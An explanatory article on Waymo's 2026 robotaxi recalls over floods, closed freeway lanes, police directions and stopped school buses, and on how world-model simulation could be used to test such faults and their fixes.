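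The flood in Waymo's February scenes was in a cul-de-sac. A car there is probably moving slowly with nobody close behind, so stopping carries little risk, and a Driver with the San Antonio fault could easily pass the test. Engineers would need a faster road, water whose depth is hard to judge, and following traffic to expose the fault. They would also need to know the depth to score the run, because a car can drive through 10 centimetres of still water, but about 45 centimetres would float a 2.2-tonne car whose underside measures 8 square metres and sits 15 centimetres off the ground.

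On the day of the incident, Waymo restricted where and when its cars drive, using weather controls and map changes. These limits make dangerous encounters rarer but don't change the chance that a car fails in one. They took effect immediately, which a new software release probably could not have, but they work only if the danger appears in forecasts and maps beforehand.

In its May filing, Waymo told NHTSA that it was still developing the final remedy. The agency replied with the note "Remedy Not Supplied" and required an amended report. Neither document describes a change to how the car decides whether to enter water.

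### Closed freeway lanes, before and after the fix

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025. The following spring, its cars entered construction zones at least 13 times, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). One car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs on April 11, and five more did so on April 19. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars received information about closures and responded to them.

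On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of them, recalled in The Washington Times (2026) that "the lanes were kind of all merging". Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

Twelve of the 13 entries happened on two days. Because the cars run the same software, the entries amount to fewer than 13 independent failures. The Phoenix closures were planned in advance, so a reliable list of roadworks could have kept the cars out without any simulation.

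Waymo gave two causes. The software might fail to recognise a construction zone, or it might give too much priority to avoiding another hazard. Waymo began installing the update on June 16. It addressed both causes and made the car slow down when it detected that it might be in a construction zone. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and let its remote staff help more when a car entered one. Freeway driving resumed from June 25.

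The problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) cites recall documents that list eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. The last three apparently involved the cars that KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reported entering an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame.

In the same week, a Waymo car tried to pass a traffic break on a San Francisco freeway. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that during a traffic break, Highway Patrol cars turn on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes to hold back traffic so crews can clear debris or a crash. Rivers reports that the Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked its way.

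California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11. Department spokesperson Jonathan Groveman told KQED that the cars posed an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working. He added that the new incidents followed the corrective actions Waymo had taken after May. The restriction will last until Waymo shows the department that it has fixed the problem.

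On November 17, Waymo said it had paused driverless freeway trips elsewhere too. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the five areas that had them: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Waymo plans to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the company filed the new recall on November 19 and was still working on the remedy.

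### Police directions and stopped school buses

Waymo filed the police-signal recall on the same day. Claims Journal reports that the recall followed a collision in which a Waymo car had obeyed an officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. The car apparently stopped obeying the directions once it could no longer see the officer.

This would be a good test for a world model, but only if the simulator also keeps track of the officer. If a van passes in front of the officer and the model generates an empty junction behind it, the Driver may be right to move off. Genie 3's visual memory of about a minute should be long enough for a passing van. Engineers could also fix the officer's position through the scene layout, if Waymo's controls allow it.

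The school bus fault came from a software release dated August 20, 2025, which changed how Waymo's cars predicted what other road users intended. Waymo explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its software was already designed to keep cars from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. After the release, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as an obstruction, and the car drove on. Waymo deployed a fix between November 5 and 17, after what it called "successful validation".

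NHTSA is now investigating whether the fix worked. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo finished deploying the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Schools in Austin documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, is examining Austin incidents from January 2026. Waymo says it has had no school bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*).

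### Whether Waymo tested these events in the World Model

The recall reports on floods, construction zones and school buses mention neither simulation nor the World Model. The phrase "successful validation" in the school bus report could refer to simulation, track tests or both. When TTNews asked in February whether Waymo had simulated the school bus failures, a spokesperson declined to say.

*Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Waymo generated synthetic scenarios before opening its freeway service, varying its car's behaviour, the actions of others and the surrounding conditions. This simulation took place at least three months before Waymo announced the World Model. The article shows that some simulation preceded the construction-zone entries, but not whether the scenarios included closed lanes.

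Critics can fairly say that Waymo's testing as a whole, including whatever simulation it used, failed to prevent these faults. But the faults don't show that the World Model failed, because Waymo may never have used it to test closures, or may have found the fault in simulation and underestimated how often it would occur on the road.

Recalls are also a biased sample of faults, because nobody outside the company hears about the ones that the simulator exposes and engineers fix before release. The recalls therefore don't show whether the model is useful. Waymo could provide a fairer measure by publishing how many serious faults it found in simulation and how many it found only on the road.

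### Spectacular events and ordinary ones

The recalls support a common criticism of rare-event simulation, that familiar but highly variable situations matter more than spectacular ones. DoNews' columnist argues that construction zones, standing water and road closures are familiar to the whole industry and must have featured in Waymo's training, but can still cause new failures when combined with a particular speed, traffic pattern or temporary sign. The columnist is criticizing the idea that a company can exhaust the long tail by listing what is in it, and doesn't blame world models for the failures.

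Rough arithmetic supports the criticism, because a small weakness in a common situation can easily cause more failures than always failing in a very rare one. In an invented example, a fleet passes a lane closure once per 1,000 freeway miles and wrongly enters one closure in 1,000, so it makes one wrong entry per million miles. If it also meets an elephant once per 100 million miles and always hits it, it makes 100 wrong entries for every elephant collision.

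Severity narrows the difference, because hitting an elephant would nearly always be serious, whereas the freeway entries have so far hurt nobody. Simulating an elephant may also show how the Driver treats objects that don't fit its usual categories, which would be useful even if no Waymo car ever meets one. A simulator that can produce an elephant may be just as useful for producing unusual arrangements of cones. The choice of February clips doesn't show how Waymo divides its testing between the two kinds of event.

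Hogan, a motoring journalist, thinks Waymo's cars handle normal conditions very well, but that driving is partly social and people improvise when an officer or a blocked road overrides the usual rules. A driver who has never seen a traffic break will usually slow down and stay behind the patrol car. Hogan expects robotaxis to learn such things through successive recalls. Simulation is supposed to make those recalls unnecessary, but it would have to generate believable police officers and reactions from everyone else.

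Waymo defends itself by pointing to its low crash rates, and says that the autumn closed-lane events caused no collisions or injuries. The spring events caused none either, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*. Hogan partly agrees with Waymo, writing that the cars avoid objects well enough that the traffic-break incident probably wouldn't have ended too badly. These recalls don't contradict the view of David Harkey of the IIHS that the cars are safer than human drivers on a limited scale.

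But the crash rates are little help in judging closed freeway lanes, because Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways. The documents list 24 entries or incidents, 13 in spring and 11 in autumn, none with a collision. If they were independent, that record would rule out only a collision risk above about 12% per entry, which leaves a lot of uncertainty where people are working on foot behind the cones. The true limit is higher, because many of the 24 involved similar cars on the same day.

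A fair comparison would also include human drivers, who enter closed lanes too. Before deciding on the school bus recall, Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often people illegally pass school buses, but the recall report gives no figures. Without knowing how often people enter freeway closures, nobody can say whether Waymo's cars do so more often.

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT's AgeLab, raises a broader objection in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so miles driven by older versions may not reflect how the current version drives. Reimer also thinks that matching human drivers is only a starting point, and that robotaxis must be "magnitudes safer" to expand. The school bus fault illustrates Reimer's first point, since it appeared with a single software release.

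### Turning one failure into a family of tests

Unlike an invented scene, a road failure has a known result, so engineers can first generate a copy of the recorded drive and run the old software in it. If the old software doesn't enter the closed lane, the copy is missing whatever caused the failure, and there is no point in testing the fix there.

Once the copy reproduces the failure, engineers can vary it. DoNews suggests changing the car's speed, the cone layout, the behaviour of neighbouring cars and the type of closure. The column describes World Engine, a research system from Hongyang Li's team at the University of Hong Kong with Huawei and Tsinghua University. The system finds dangerous scenes in real driving logs, rebuilds them as interactive simulations, and generates similar traffic situations for testing and further training.

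The choice of variants matters because some can't reveal the fault. A car of width $w$ that moves forward at speed $v$ and sideways at speed $u$ needs an opening in the line of cones of about

$$g = \frac{w\,v}{u}$$

A car 2 metres wide that moves sideways at 1.5 metres per second, as in an ordinary lane change, needs a gap of 12 metres at 20 mph, 27 metres at 45 mph and 39 metres at 65 mph. If the cones are 15 metres apart, the car fits through any gap at 20 mph. At 45 mph it fits only where a cone is missing, and at 65 mph only where two neighbouring cones are missing.

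Where the gaps between cones are too narrow for the car, its ordinary collision avoidance should keep it out even if it has not detected that the lane is closed. The car could therefore pass a test set with perfectly spaced cones and fast traffic and still have the fault. Cones shift and fall over on real roads, so displaced and fallen cones are natural variants to include.

Engineers would also vary the two causes that Waymo identified. They could show the closure signs clearly, hide them behind a truck or remove them, and run each version with and without another hazard to avoid. Combining three speeds, three cone layouts, three sign conditions, two hazard settings and three kinds of light would turn one failure into 162 tests. For the flood, the variables would include water depth, current, speed limit and the distance to the car behind.

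The family also needs scenes in which the car should keep driving. The June update made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. If the software became too sensitive, a car could brake on an open freeway because of a few cones on the shoulder, and the car behind could hit it. The columnist warns about this kind of side effect and cites research by Shuo Feng of Tsinghua University and colleagues at the University of Michigan. They found that training can make a driving model safer in some situations and less safe in others, which they call a seesaw effect.

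A new release should therefore have to pass the old test families as well as the new one. The August 2025 change to Waymo's prediction software wasn't about school buses, but a test in which a car waits for a bus while other traffic tries to pass might have exposed the fault before any car drove on past a bus.

### How much testing a fix needs

Closed-lane incidents returned, so the June remedy was not enough. The update may have covered only some kinds of closure, or a later release may have undone part of it. Waymo may also have been driving more freeway miles by October, so that even a smaller chance of failure produced a noticeable number of incidents. The newer hardware may have played a part too, since the June recall covered only fifth-generation vehicles and the November one includes the sixth generation.

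Common events need much more testing than a few hundred runs. If, for illustration, Waymo's fleet passed 500 freeway closures a day in the 40 days from October 1 to November 9, the 11 incidents would be 11 failures in 20,000 closures, or one in about 1,800. A fault that rare would go unnoticed in 300 random simulated closures about 85% of the time. Ruling it out with 95% confidence would take about 5,400 runs without a failure.

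The simulator would also have to be extremely accurate. At that failure rate, a sim-to-real gap of five percentage points would be about 90 times the risk engineers are trying to measure. Simulating closures is therefore better for finding faults than for proving that a fix has removed them.

Closures are common enough to check the simulator against reality. Before each freeway test with a specialist on board, Waymo could use simulation to predict which closures the Driver will misjudge, then compare the predictions with what happens. If the Driver misjudges closures it handled well in simulation, the simulator is missing something important, and Waymo would learn this while a specialist could still take the wheel.
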